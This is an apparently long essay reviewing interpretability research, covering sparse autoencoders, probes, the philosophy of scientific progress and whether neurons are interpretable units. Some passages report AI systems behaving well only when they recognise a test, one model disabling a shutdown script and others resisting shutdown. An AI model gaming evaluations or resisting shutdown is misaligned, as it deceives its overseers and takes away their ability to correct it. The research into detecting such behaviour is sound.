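The comparison is a little unfair to SAEs as a tool for explanation. A probe learns from labelled examples of what it has to detect, whereas an SAE finds its features without labels. And a direction that detects harmful intent perfectly may still have no effect on how the model responds. The result counts more against the hope that SAEs recover the model's own basic concepts. Later work by Korznikov and colleagues, using artificial data whose true features they knew, has weakened that hope further.

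### DeepMind's pragmatic programme

In December 2025, the team explained a broader change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks, for several reasons:

- SAEs leave a substantial reconstruction error, which shows no sign of going away.
- Networks can repair themselves, as GPT-2 does with its backup name movers, so interventions give unclear results.
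- Superposition may spread a feature across several layers.
- Current models write out long chains of reasoning and use tools over many steps, which is far more complicated than predicting one word.
- Models designed to be interpretable still cost too much to build at the scale of leading models.

The Google DeepMind team thinks that networks contain some clear structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb. It attributes past successes to the clear structure. This view is close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott say about exceptions, but the team draws a more hopeful conclusion. It wants to find out how much it can do with the clear structure while ignoring the rest or limiting its effects.

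The team now measures progress with *proxy tasks*. A researcher starts with a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, such as stopping models from behaving differently when someone is testing them. The researcher then chooses an objective task on a current model, where success would be evidence of progress towards that goal. Lower reconstruction error does not qualify, because no one knows how much error is acceptable or what a given reduction makes possible. The team advises researchers to try the simplest methods first. It advises those who prefer to explore freely to stop after a fixed period, ideally two weeks, and look for a task that tests what they think they have learned.

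Its main example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the company ran its usual tests for *misaligned* behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what developers intend, and found a rate of zero. The model had become good at recognising tests and was behaving well in order to pass them. Researchers led by Jack Lindsey reduced this awareness with a *steering vector*, the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts:

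v = h(prompt that suggests a test) − h(prompt that does not)

h′ = h − αv

Here h is the list of activations at one place in the model, and α sets how much of the vector to subtract while the model runs. With the awareness suppressed, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025), who leads the DeepMind team, emphasised that this simple subtraction had worked better than more complex methods. SAEs had not outperformed it, despite years of work on them. The researchers also understood very little of what was happening inside the model.

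Nanda had already told Wiblin, an interviewer for the 80,000 Hours podcast, that the most ambitious vision for the field was probably dead. But the programme still allows for understanding. A proxy task can be to discover a goal that other researchers have secretly trained into a model, or to predict what a change to a prompt will do. The team rejects explanations that no one has tested except in interpretability's own terms. It would count a successful prediction about blackmail as better evidence than showing that an SAE feature looks meaningful.

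### How much the findings have influenced other work

If findings are valuable without adding up to an understanding of a network, people outside the field should be using them. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, call work *actionable* if it changes the decisions people make for purposes other than interpretability. They found that much of the field does not meet this standard. Of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 per cent had at least one reviewer who complained that the work was not actionable enough. Orgad and colleagues also cite AxBench, a set of tests in which ordinary prompting and further training often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did.

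*From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of interpretability research's influence. It analysed citations among 185,384 papers, starting from those published between 2018 and 2023 at two leading conferences on language processing, and surveyed 138 people in that field. Most citations of interpretability papers came from papers outside interpretability. More than a third of the outside papers that the ten most-cited interpretability papers had strongly influenced proposed a new method. But no interpretability work had strongly influenced 28 of the 50 most-cited outside papers.

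Most respondents to the survey thought that progress over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability, but not impossible. People who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than outsiders did. When Mosbach and colleagues asked what was missing, a quarter of the answers mentioned the big picture or a unified understanding.

Orgad and colleagues, who include Mosbach, conclude from the citation study that the field's influence is mostly conceptual, since most citations do not credit it with changing training, design or evaluation. The new methods are evidence of a more practical influence. However, Mosbach and colleagues defined interpretability so broadly that their data include, for example, datasets that test models for stereotypes, so their figures are weak evidence about circuits in particular.

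Individual cases are more informative about mechanisms. Orgad and colleagues report that induction heads directly influenced the design of Mamba, a state-space model, because earlier state-space models had no comparable mechanism. Another finding, that MLPs behave somewhat like a key-value memory, led to methods for changing single facts in a model. Neither advance required a complete account of a large network. But both depend on an explanation of how some part works, so they are better evidence for the value of partial understanding than for the value of tools that nobody understands.

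### Whether tools can accumulate without a theory

Probes show that tools can improve without much theory. In January 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reported that probes usefully complement other classifiers in detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers improved the probes' design, and AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better algorithms, improved it further. Everyone can test new probes against earlier ones on the same examples, so gains are easy to recognise.

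The same work found that probes still have trouble when inputs differ from those they were trained on. Smith and colleagues' probe had scored 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts less than a year earlier. Both results can be correct, since inputs can be unfamiliar in many ways. But researchers have no theory for predicting which changes will make a probe fail, so they have to test each one, and they cannot test changes that no one has thought of.

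Google DeepMind encountered a similar limit when it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down partway through a series of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the prompt stated that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied. Palisade, a research organisation, then found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this instruction. The DeepMind team could only guess that models specialised for coding treat such a script as a puzzle. A mechanistic explanation of Gemini might not have applied to Codex either, but it would have given researchers something specific to look for in Codex.

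The need for understanding is clearest with Sonnet 4.5. Lindsey's team found that several steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test, yet did not make it more likely to attempt blackmail. The subtraction worked without a theory, but researchers need to know what each vector changes to decide which one reveals how the model would really behave. A vector for awareness of tests might also contain something related to bad behaviour, and so cause the misconduct it seems to expose. The DeepMind team does not think this happened, but considers it an important possibility to check.

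*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 critique, objects to how the programme selects research. Interpretability researchers do the extra work of looking inside a model, but have to compete with methods that avoid it. The research that wins this competition survives, and it may not be the research that produced understanding. A reader of the DeepMind post took the opposite view and quoted the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who held that a paradigm gains its status by solving problems that practitioners consider acute. On that view, competition over tasks would be the way to test a theory. But Kuhn was describing frameworks that solve several problems, and a steering vector that solves one problem and a probe that solves another are not yet a framework.

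The team has since moved further from its original aims. It now publishes updates as Google DeepMind's Language Model Interpretability team, without the word "mechanistic". One update describes very simple AI agents that reliably find differences in behaviour between models. The team also works on detectors for deception, which will be most valuable if they work on future models that researchers cannot test today.

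### The defence of full reverse engineering

A few days after the DeepMind post, Gao (2025), a researcher at OpenAI, defended the goal that the DeepMind researchers had abandoned. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* compares fixing a model without understanding it to changing settings in faulty software until it works again. The fix may last, but no one knows what will break it. Someone who knows why a method works has a better chance of noticing when the reason no longer applies. Gao expects this to matter because future AI systems will probably be very different from current ones.

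Gao also argues that the ambitious programme is making measurable progress. The circuit for choosing between Mary and John contained 26 whole attention heads. Gao and colleagues trained models whose weights are mostly zero, and in these, about half a dozen neurons and single numbers within heads explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect because the team built these models to be interpretable. Every existing explanation still scores zero on the strictest tests Gao knows of. Gao sees this as plenty of room for improvement and hopes for a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a 2018 model, as a step towards larger ones.

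One reader replied that full understanding is unattainable because a network absorbs so much of the world's detail. To answer even one question about a network with certainty, a person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in it invalidates the answer. This is the problem of exceptions again, and it applies to an explanation of any length. The reader saw little reason to call the programme ambitious rather than pragmatic if Gao would settle for answers that are more reliable but not certain.

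Richard Ngo, another critic of the DeepMind programme, objected to judging research by its expected use. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them. Google DeepMind accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, and describes full reverse engineering as one bet among several. Gao admits that full reverse engineering may be impossible. In practice, the two sides disagree mainly about how much of the field's effort it deserves.

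There are many possible positions between theirs. Researchers would not need to explain the whole network to predict when a probe for harmful intent will fail, but they would need to know which earlier parts produce the signal the probe detects, what else can produce it, and whether the model can act on a harmful request without that signal. Separate findings cannot provide that knowledge unless some of them connect.

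## What would count as findings adding up

Two researchers can accept the same list of circuits and still disagree about whether it amounts to progress. Philosophers have long argued about what progress is in science as a whole, and whether a growing list of findings counts as progress depends on which of their main accounts one accepts.

### Four accounts of progress

*What is Scientific Progress?* (Bird 2007) gives the simplest account, that science progresses exactly when it accumulates knowledge. *Scientific Progress*, Dellsén's overview of the debate, explains that this requires scientists to believe a claim that is true and justified by evidence. By this standard, every correct and well-tested circuit is progress, even if it is unrelated to any other circuit. Bird's account also covers some corrections. A false theory usually implies weaker claims that are true, and science progresses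 when scientists come to know more of these. For example, the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models did not hold up, but researchers now know that the heads copy repeated patterns.

Dellsén thinks this makes progress too easy. In a 2016 article also called *Scientific Progress*, Dellsén imagines inexperienced scientists who watch seagulls around New York City and write down only the date and time of each sighting, not where they went or how many of them were looking. Every entry is true and justified, but the list doesn't help anyone explain or predict anything about seagulls. Bird had imagined a team that counts and classifies the billions of grains of sand on a beach, and accepted that such work adds little to progress because it adds little to understanding.

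Dellsén concludes that science progresses when scientists grasp how to correctly explain or predict more aspects of the world. They may do so before they have much evidence, as Einstein did in 1905 when he explained Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid, using a theory of heat that was still highly speculative. Dellsén thinks raw data can promote progress without being progress. In *Understanding scientific progress*, Dellsén (2021) adds that scientists must make their results public, so a circuit that a company keeps to itself would not count as progress.

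On this account, a probe result that nobody can use to explain or predict anything is like the list of seagulls. A tested circuit is better because it explains at least one behaviour. A finding that let researchers predict behaviours they had not yet studied would be worth much more.

The philosopher Larry Laudan held that science progresses when its theories solve more problems, or more important ones, and leave fewer unsolved. Researchers in each tradition decide what counts as a problem and what solves it, and the solutions need not be true. Bird objects that this counts too much as progress. The medieval scholar Nicole Oresme believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds, and a theory of why it did so would "solve" a problem that does not exist. Interpretability researchers have done something close to this. They took high automatic scores as a sign that they had found meaningful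 SAE features, until Heap and colleagues got similar scores from random networks. On Laudan's account, that discovery might even look like a step backwards, because it reopened problems that the field had considered solved. But Laudan also counts solutions to *conceptual* problems, such as a contradiction within a theory, so a definition of "feature" that removed the present confusion would be progress even if researchers found no new features.

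Kuhn put more weight on the framework in which scientists work, the *paradigm*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress*, he later described it as a constellation of general laws, models, values and exemplary solutions to problems. While a paradigm lasts, scientists use it to solve puzzles, and their list of results grows. If too many puzzles stay unsolved, scientists may replace the paradigm. Kuhn denied that anyone can judge whether theories from after such a revolution are truer than those from before it. A growing list of results is therefore weak evidence of long-run progress, because scientists may discard the terms it is written in when they change paradigms.

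The four accounts would judge two invented cases as follows:

| Account | 50 correct circuits with nothing in common | A pattern that explains all 50, with little evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (Bird) | Progress | No progress until evidence justifies it |
| Understanding (Dellsén) | Progress, one behaviour at a time | Considerable progress, if the pattern is correct |
| Problem-solving (Laudan) | Progress, if the field treats each circuit as a solution | Progress, if the field accepts the pattern as a solution |
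| Frameworks (Kuhn) | Ordinary work within a framework | Possibly the start of a new framework |

Someone who complains that a field is "data rich, but theory poor" accepts that it has progressed in Bird's sense but doubts that it has progressed much in Dellsén's. Bird's account can't settle the disagreement about interpretability, because even a list of unconnected findings can count as progress under it.

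### Unification

Some philosophers think that explaining things means connecting them. Newton, for example, used the same laws for falling objects and for planets, and Maxwell combined electricity and magnetism in one theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* credits Michael Friedman with an important early version of this idea, in 1974, and Philip Kitcher with the most developed one. In Kitcher's version, scientists explain the world by using the same few patterns of argument again and again to derive many facts. This reduces the number of facts they have to accept without explanation.

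An invented example shows what this would mean for circuits. Suppose researchers have described 50 circuits separately, and each description has 20 entries, such as "this head copies the token it attends to". They then notice that the circuits all combine the same 10 patterns. Each pattern takes 20 entries to describe, but a recipe of 5 entries is enough to specify how a given circuit combines them:

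separate descriptions: 50 × 20 = 1,000 entries

shared patterns: 10 × 20 + 50 × 5 = 450 entries

The difference grows as circuits are added to the list. A fifty-first circuit adds 20 entries to the separate descriptions but only 5 to the shared ones if it uses known patterns. If it needs a new pattern, it adds 25 entries to the shared ones. With 38 patterns instead of 10, the shared description of the 50 circuits would have 1,010 entries, slightly more than the 1,000 in the separate descriptions. Unification therefore depends on how often the same patterns recur, which researchers can find out only by studying the circuits.

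They could also cheat by choosing vague patterns. "Some parts pass information to other parts" fits every circuit without explaining any of them. Kitcher says patterns should be *stringent*, meaning that they tightly restrict the arguments that fit them. In the example, vague patterns would also make the recipes longer, because the recipes would have to supply the missing details.

A short description can still fail to explain. An astronomer can use the same laws to calculate the planets' positions and speeds next year from their present ones, or the present ones from next year's. Both calculations are equally unified, but most people would say that only the earlier state explains the later one. Researchers may likewise find a neat rule for calculating the activations in a network's early layer from those in a later layer. They need to know the direction of the computation, and often the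 results of interventions, to tell which regularities explain anything.

Kitcher (1989), in *Explanatory Unification and Causal Structure*, also argues that a complete causal history can be the wrong explanation. Suppose a city's hospitals deliver about 1.04 boys for every girl over a century. The full history would cover every conception and pregnancy, but nobody trying to understand the ratio would ask for it. Kitcher's explanation is that natural selection favours roughly equal numbers of males and females at reproductive age, and that more males die before reaching that age.

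Researchers can record every step of a neural network's computation, which is equivalent to having the full history. The birth ratio example helps explain why they can have this record and still feel that they don't understand the network. It also gives some support to theorists of training, because the explanation of the ratio comes from the process that shaped the species rather than from any single birth.

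### A ladder of claims

A finding has to be strong enough before anyone can build on it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, proposed principles for judging what a finding establishes. One can arrange most of them as a ladder, on which each rung is a stronger claim:

1. *Present.* Researchers can read a piece of information from the activations.
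2. *Used.* The network's later computation depends on that information.
3. *Role.* Researchers know what operation a part performs, and not only that the part matters.
4. *Organisation.* They know how the roles depend on one another.
5. *Constancy.* They know what stays the same in other networks or under other conditions.

Hu and colleagues don't intend these questions to be answered in a fixed order. A study may address only some of them, and an answer to one may force researchers to reconsider another. They also warn that, for every question, results depend partly on how researchers measure, and that the choice of what to study is itself a hypothesis. A researcher who looks for interpretable neurons will often find some, even if the computation is organised at another level. In one brain area, for example, scientists could still read off the details of a task after excluding every neuron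 selective for those details.

It is easy to mistake evidence that a part is used for evidence of its role, as Hu and colleagues illustrate with the zebra finch, a songbird. When scientists suddenly silence a certain region of the bird's brain, its singing breaks down at once. When they destroy the region permanently, the singing deteriorates only for a while and then recovers. The sudden silencing disturbed other circuits that receive signals from the region, so the immediate breakdown does not show that the region itself produces a necessary part of the song.

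Networks also adjust to interventions, as GPT-2 does with its backup name movers, and how much they adjust varies with the input. So the size of an intervention's effect depends on the rest of the network as well as on the part. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers state which operation they think a part performs, then predict where and when an intervention should have an effect, and which later quantities should change and which should stay the same.

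For the organisation of roles, they describe an experiment by Li and colleagues on mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, neurons on both sides of the brain showed activity that predicted the movement. Each side might have maintained this activity alone, or the two might have depended on each other. When the researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both, it had not recovered by the end of the wait. The two results together, but neither alone, suggest that either side can maintain the plan for the movement and restore it in the other.

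Several earlier findings fit fairly clearly on this ladder. The direction that separated triggered from untriggered prompts is on the lowest rung. Wang and colleagues' circuit for Mary and John reaches the fourth, though only for one model and one kind of sentence. Researchers can't get from "present" to "role" by collecting more probe results. But even if they took 50 circuits to the top, they could still have 50 separate explanations, so the ladder is a better test of the quality of findings than of the connections between them.

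### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive claims

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) set three standards for a claim. It should be *falsifiable*, meaning that some test could prove it wrong. It should be *reproducible*, meaning that researchers find the same mechanism in repeated runs and on somewhat different inputs. And it should be *predictive*, leading to correct expectations about cases nobody has examined. Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further by making falsifiability part of their definition of mechanistic interpretability.

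Lee and colleagues use a translation example to show why the standards differ. A model translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish has to choose a gender for the doctor. It chooses the masculine, and researchers find a neuron that causes the choice. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron could then mean "doctor", in which case the model is biased, or "male", in which case it may not be. On such data, both interpretations are falsifiable and hold up every time, so repeating the experiment won't show which is right. Their predictions differ only for new cases, such as a woman who is a doctor or a man who is not.

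The paper rates four families of method:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which must base their answers on concepts that experts have chosen | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps, which show where a model's attention heads look | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family meets all three standards. SAEs rate poorly on reproducibility because evidence suggests that their features depend on the data used to train them. In one case, a feature for refusing requests, found with text from chats, did not carry over to web text. Probes rate well, but a reproducible result may have nothing to do with what a network has learned, since a probe can also consistently read the sentiment of film reviews from networks with random weights. The ratings are rough, and a careful study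 can do better than its method's average. Predictions are the most useful standard here because they can separate explanations that fit everything observed so far.

### Whether the field has a paradigm

Researchers also disagree about whether interpretability has a framework of the kind Kuhn described. Many call the field "pre-paradigmatic", but the forum post *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* argues that it inherited a paradigm from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the tradition of modelling thought with networks of simple units. It took from them the ideas that networks represent things, that a representation can be spread over many neurons, and that representations can overlap.

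Within this paradigm, the post distinguishes two "waves". From about 2012 to 2021, researchers mainly showed that networks contain interpretable structure. Polysemantic neurons caused a crisis, which superposition and SAEs appeared to resolve from 2022. The second wave then ran into problems, including the lack of a satisfactory definition of a feature and mixed results on practical tasks. The post dates a new crisis to about 2025 and identifies the disappointing SAE results of Smith and colleagues as its final trigger. It tentatively suggests that the next wave might start from a network's weights instead of its activations.

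One reader who replied in the comments had argued in an earlier post that the field lacks good paradigms. The post judged several candidates by how well supported they are, how widely they apply and how well others can build on them. It rated the 2021 framework for transformers very highly, but found it too close to the basic arithmetic to answer the questions people care about, much as a complete account of an animal's chemistry would not reveal whether it has goals. It gave a lower rating to the idea that features are directions, because the idea seldom predicts what researchers will find. If they fail to find a direction for some concept, they can blame the data or the model rather than the idea.

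The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Both think the present framework is inadequate, and the first post concedes that the field could reasonably count as pre-paradigmatic if it is regarded as a branch of machine learning. The label still affects how one reads the field's history, because changes of direction look like false starts if there is no paradigm and like the crises Kuhn expected in a working science if there is one. Another reader doubted the inherited framework itself because, in that reader's view, it has not taken researchers very far even though they have had intelligent systems that are easy to experiment on for several years.

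### Five tests

These ideas suggest five tests that the field as a whole could pass or fail. Each test is more relevant to some of the four views than to others.

*The basic parts stay settled.* Findings can build on one another only if researchers can state them in common terms. The units can still change, as they did in physics. Physicists revised their account of the atom several times after John Dalton, who thought it indivisible, and each revision improved on the one before. Findings would fail to add up if researchers kept changing units, from neurons to SAE features to something else, and couldn't restate the old findings in the new terms. That would count against the view that findings are converging, since its first claim is that features are the fundamental units. It would also support Roland's diagnosis of neuroscience, that the guiding concepts are wrong.

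*Rival explanations are reconciled.* Two groups may explain the same behaviour of the same network differently. If the field is working well, someone will either rule out one explanation by experiment or show that both describe the same mechanism. If nobody can do either and both explanations keep passing every test, there may be no single answer to how the network does it. That would weaken the hopeful view and Gao's programme of full reverse engineering. It would weaken Google DeepMind's pragmatic programme less, because a detector can work whichever explanation is right.

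*Findings transfer.* Success with one model or task should reduce the work needed for the next, as with the circuit that needs 5 new entries instead of 20. The field would fail this test if researchers had to start over with every new model, even for familiar behaviours. That would count directly against universality, and it would be awkward for theorists of training, who expect common principles of training to produce common structure.

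If findings add up, someone who understands the circuits for two tasks should be able to work out much of what the network will do with a prompt that involves both. If researchers have to discover afresh each time how the circuits interact, Olah's plan to build up from small, certain claims will not explain the whole network. Hendrycks and Hiscott would expect this, since they think a network's behaviour depends on a huge number of weak interactions. Successful predictions from the separate circuits would be strong evidence against their view and against the comparison with neuroscience.

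*The result predicts new behaviour.* Researchers should predict behaviour in varied cases before they see it. In Dellsén's example, someone who can forecast changes in the weather from many different barometer readings understands the weather a little, but one correct forecast of a storm would not be enough. The predictions should also be better than those of someone who has only watched the network's behaviour. Wang and colleagues' prediction about a second "Mary" came true, but it may not meet this standard. If explanations fit only what researchers had already observed, they would fail this test, which would weaken the hopeful view most. It would also weaken the theory of training, which Simon and colleagues want to be predictive, and the more modest hope that people can use partial explanations to tell when a model is about to do something unexpected.

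## Have researchers found the right parts to study?

Researchers have changed their minds twice about which parts of a network to describe. They began with neurons, and after 2022 many moved to SAE features. In late 2026 several groups went back to neurons, and one researcher argued that the main reason for leaving them had been a mistake. An explanation's *unit of analysis* is the kind of part it describes. If findings about one unit don't carry over to the next, researchers have to start cataloguing a network's parts again each time they change units.

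### Why researchers left neurons

Researchers have a good mathematical reason to start with neurons. If they replaced the numbers in the residual stream with mixtures of those numbers and adjusted the weights to compensate, the network would behave identically, so no single number in the stream is special. The same change fails with neurons, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, and applying it to mixtures would give different results. Elhage and colleagues, in their work on toy models, call neurons a *privileged basis* for this reason. A privileged basis makes a network's features more likely to line up with neurons, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

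The most famous exception was a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* also described a car detector that fed into several neurons in the next layer that mostly detected dogs. Olah and colleagues thought the network was storing "car" among the dog neurons to save space. This mixing looked worse in language models. One neuron in a small model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

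Observations like these show that neurons are polysemantic, but superposition is only one possible explanation. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists others. The simplest is that the features are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and "cat" is the direction (1, 1) while "car" is (1, −1). The first neuron goes up for both cats and cars, and the second goes up for cats and down for cars. Both neurons look polysemantic, but there is no superposition because the layer has as many neurons as features.

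In 2022, toy models built by Elhage and colleagues made superposition the leading explanation for neurons that mix features. They suggested thinking of a real network as a noisy imitation of a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron. If so, the mixtures in the real network's neurons are accidental, and researchers have to recover the larger network to find the right parts to study. Elhage and colleagues cautioned, however, that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

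An SAE's long list of items is an attempt to recover that larger network. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in *Towards Monosemanticity* in 2023, on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. A rater scored neurons and SAE features on how well they could be explained, without knowing which were which. The median feature scored 12 out of 14 and the median neuron scored 0, which, as Cammarata notes, means the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Some features responded almost only to Arabic script or to DNA sequences, which no single neuron did.

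The paper also revealed a possible problem with SAEs. A small SAE had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, while a larger SAE for the same layer had three. The researchers could interpret all of them, but the number of base64 features evidently depended on how many features in total they had set the SAE to learn.

### Features that change with the SAE

If SAE features are a network's own units, two SAEs trained on the same network should find the same ones. Leask and colleagues examined this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). In their usage, a canonical set of units would be complete, and none of its members would break down into simpler ones.

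To test whether a small sparse autoencoder (SAE) had found every feature, researchers inserted features from a larger SAE into it. Some only duplicated what the small SAE already had, but others improved its reconstruction of the network's activations, so it had missed something. To test whether the features were simple, the researchers trained a second SAE on the directions the first had learned. A feature for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among other things. Small SAEs therefore leave features out, and large ones contain features that are really combinations. There may be no size at which both problems go away.

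Paulo and Belrose found a more basic kind of instability the same year, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained SAEs of the same design on the same activations from Llama 3 8B and changed only the *seed*, which sets the random starting weights. Of about 131,000 items in an SAE, 30 per cent turned up under different seeds, so the other 92,000 or so depend on an arbitrary choice unrelated to the language model. Older SAEs with the standard sparsity penalty were more stable than the newer TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of what the model uses.

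SAEs may still be finding something real. Gerasimov and colleagues reported in 2026 that *subspaces* can recur even when single features do not. A subspace is the set of all points that can be made by mixing a few directions, such as the plane made from two. Suppose one SAE learns the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another learns (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). The SAEs share no directions, and the closest matches between them have a similarity of only 0.8. Yet mixing either SAE's directions produces the same plane.

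If this is the usual situation, much of the work on SAEs could still hold in a weaker form. A researcher who labelled one direction "legal language" may have been right that this region of the activations concerns legal language, and mistaken only in treating that direction as a unit. But a plane is harder to label than a line, and the researcher has to explain what varies within it.

Google DeepMind had already found SAEs disappointing as detectors, and these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that SAE features are natural units. Researchers have kept using SAEs anyway. In June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a new version that averages over a whole turn of a conversation. SAEs can be useful for exploring a network even if their features are partly arbitrary, as long as nobody builds a theory that assumes otherwise.

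### Dividing up the weights

Part of the difficulty may be that an SAE sees only activations, which reflect the structure of the text as well as that of the network. That would explain why SAEs find tidy features in networks with random weights. *Parameter decomposition* starts from the weights instead. In its first version, which Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues published in 2025, researchers write all of a network's weights as a sum:

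W = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Each P is a full set of weights, mostly close to zero, that is meant to correspond to one mechanism. A second round of training is designed to find Ps that add up to the original network, with each P as simple as possible and as few as possible needed for any given input. If the model is completing a sentence about Paris, removing the Ps for French grammar or arithmetic shouldn't change the answer. In tests on small artificial networks with known mechanisms, the method recovered those mechanisms.

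This approach is attractive because gradient descent acts on weights, so a theory of training might be able to describe pieces of this kind, as it describes the paths in a deep linear network. But researchers still have to choose how to measure simplicity and how heavily to weigh it, and those choices could matter as much as the size of an SAE.

### Cammarata's case for neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had not needed any of these replacements. The argument, presented as a working hypothesis, is in part a retraction, because Cammarata had helped write *Zoom In* and had started the project that used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2.

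The first part goes back to the old examples. On this reading, the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an *MIT Technology Review* article on the essay. The car detector fed into dog neurons, but Cammarata points out that storing "car" there would be useful only if a later neuron read it back out, and none does. Cammarata, who found that circuit with Olah in 2019, never saw another like it and knows of no one who has published one. The argument about the circuit seems quite strong, since it rests on a failed prediction of the superposition account. The V shape is less convincing by itself, because a person who looks for something that two kinds of picture share will usually find it. It would help to know whether the neuron responds to a plain V without a cat or car.

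Cammarata then retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, and between 99 and 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. Almost none of them had been interpretable in the original InceptionV1, which had seemed to confirm that networks mix concepts arbitrarily. Cammarata blames faults in the original architecture, made worse by weak tools for looking at the neurons.

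The more informative experiment varied the size of the network across a 300-fold range. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts. For example, a small version had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had several neurons for specific kinds. If networks use superposition when they run short of neurons, the small versions should instead have had many neurons that each responded to a mixture of unrelated things.

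This contradicts the usual lesson from the toy models but is consistent with the models themselves. The features in the basic experiment were independent of each other, so a network that ran short of space had no broader feature to represent instead. Real cars resemble each other, so a network can save space by treating them alike. It is still unknown which of these happens in a language model, where many rare facts have little in common, and experiments on vision models cannot settle it.

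Two older results are reasons for caution about the retrained network. *Softmax Linear Units*, from 2022, reported that changing a transformer's nonlinear function made many more of its neurons interpretable with little loss of performance. But it also reported evidence that the change had made some features clearer by hiding others. Even if a high share of a network's neurons are readable, much of its computation could therefore happen elsewhere, so it matters how much of the network's behaviour the readable neurons account for.

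The other result concerns AlexNet, an image network from 2012. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* compared its neurons with *principal components*, the directions along which activations vary most. In one layer, capturing 80 per cent of the variation took 42 components or 2,782 neurons. This is evidence that AlexNet spreads information over many neurons, but variation is only a rough guide to what a network uses. AlexNet is also older than InceptionV1, so Cammarata could reasonably say it had the same kind of fault.

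### What counts as one thing

Cammarata makes the same claim about language models, where the evidence is newer and less complete. Neurons in most recent language models have a slightly more complicated form than the older kind:

a = σ(g · x)(u · x)

output = a w

Here x is the state of the residual stream, g and u are the neuron's two lists of input weights, and σ is a function that stays near zero when its input is strongly negative. The neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers, w, by its activation a and adds the result to the stream. The factor with g works like a gate, and when it is open, the sign of u · x determines whether the neuron adds or subtracts a multiple of w. One neuron can therefore have two different effects, so Cammarata examines each sign, or *pole*, separately.

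In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimated that about 90 per cent of poles have one main role, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent have two related roles, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, the GPT-2 project found fewer than 2 per cent of neurons interpretable.

That difference comes partly from better tools and a better model, and partly from a broader idea of what counts as one thing. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. Cammarata watched such neurons develop during training and calls the pattern *recursive generalization*. A neuron starts to detect new things, each related to something it already detected. Even the least legible neurons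 in a retrained InceptionV1 turned out to have expanded to related things.

Watching the neuron develop is better than guessing at a connection afterwards. But a chain of related steps can lead almost anywhere, and someone who knows that a neuron responds to "diy" could not have predicted "do it yourself" from the letters alone.

The estimate also depends on the threshold below which an activation no longer counts. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata says the percentages change with the threshold, and nearly left them out. They are best read as a sign that most strong activations make sense to someone who looks closely. That is quite different from what researchers believed in 2023.

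### Removing, predicting and simulating neurons

A month later, Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire gave stronger evidence for some of this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. Each layer of such a model has many separate groups of neurons, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them.

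| What they tested | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether weak activations matter | Set the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert activations to zero | The model's error rose by 2.9 per cent |
| Whether a description predicts a neuron | Asked a judge model, given the description, whether the neuron would fire on a passage | 95 per cent correct, against random text |
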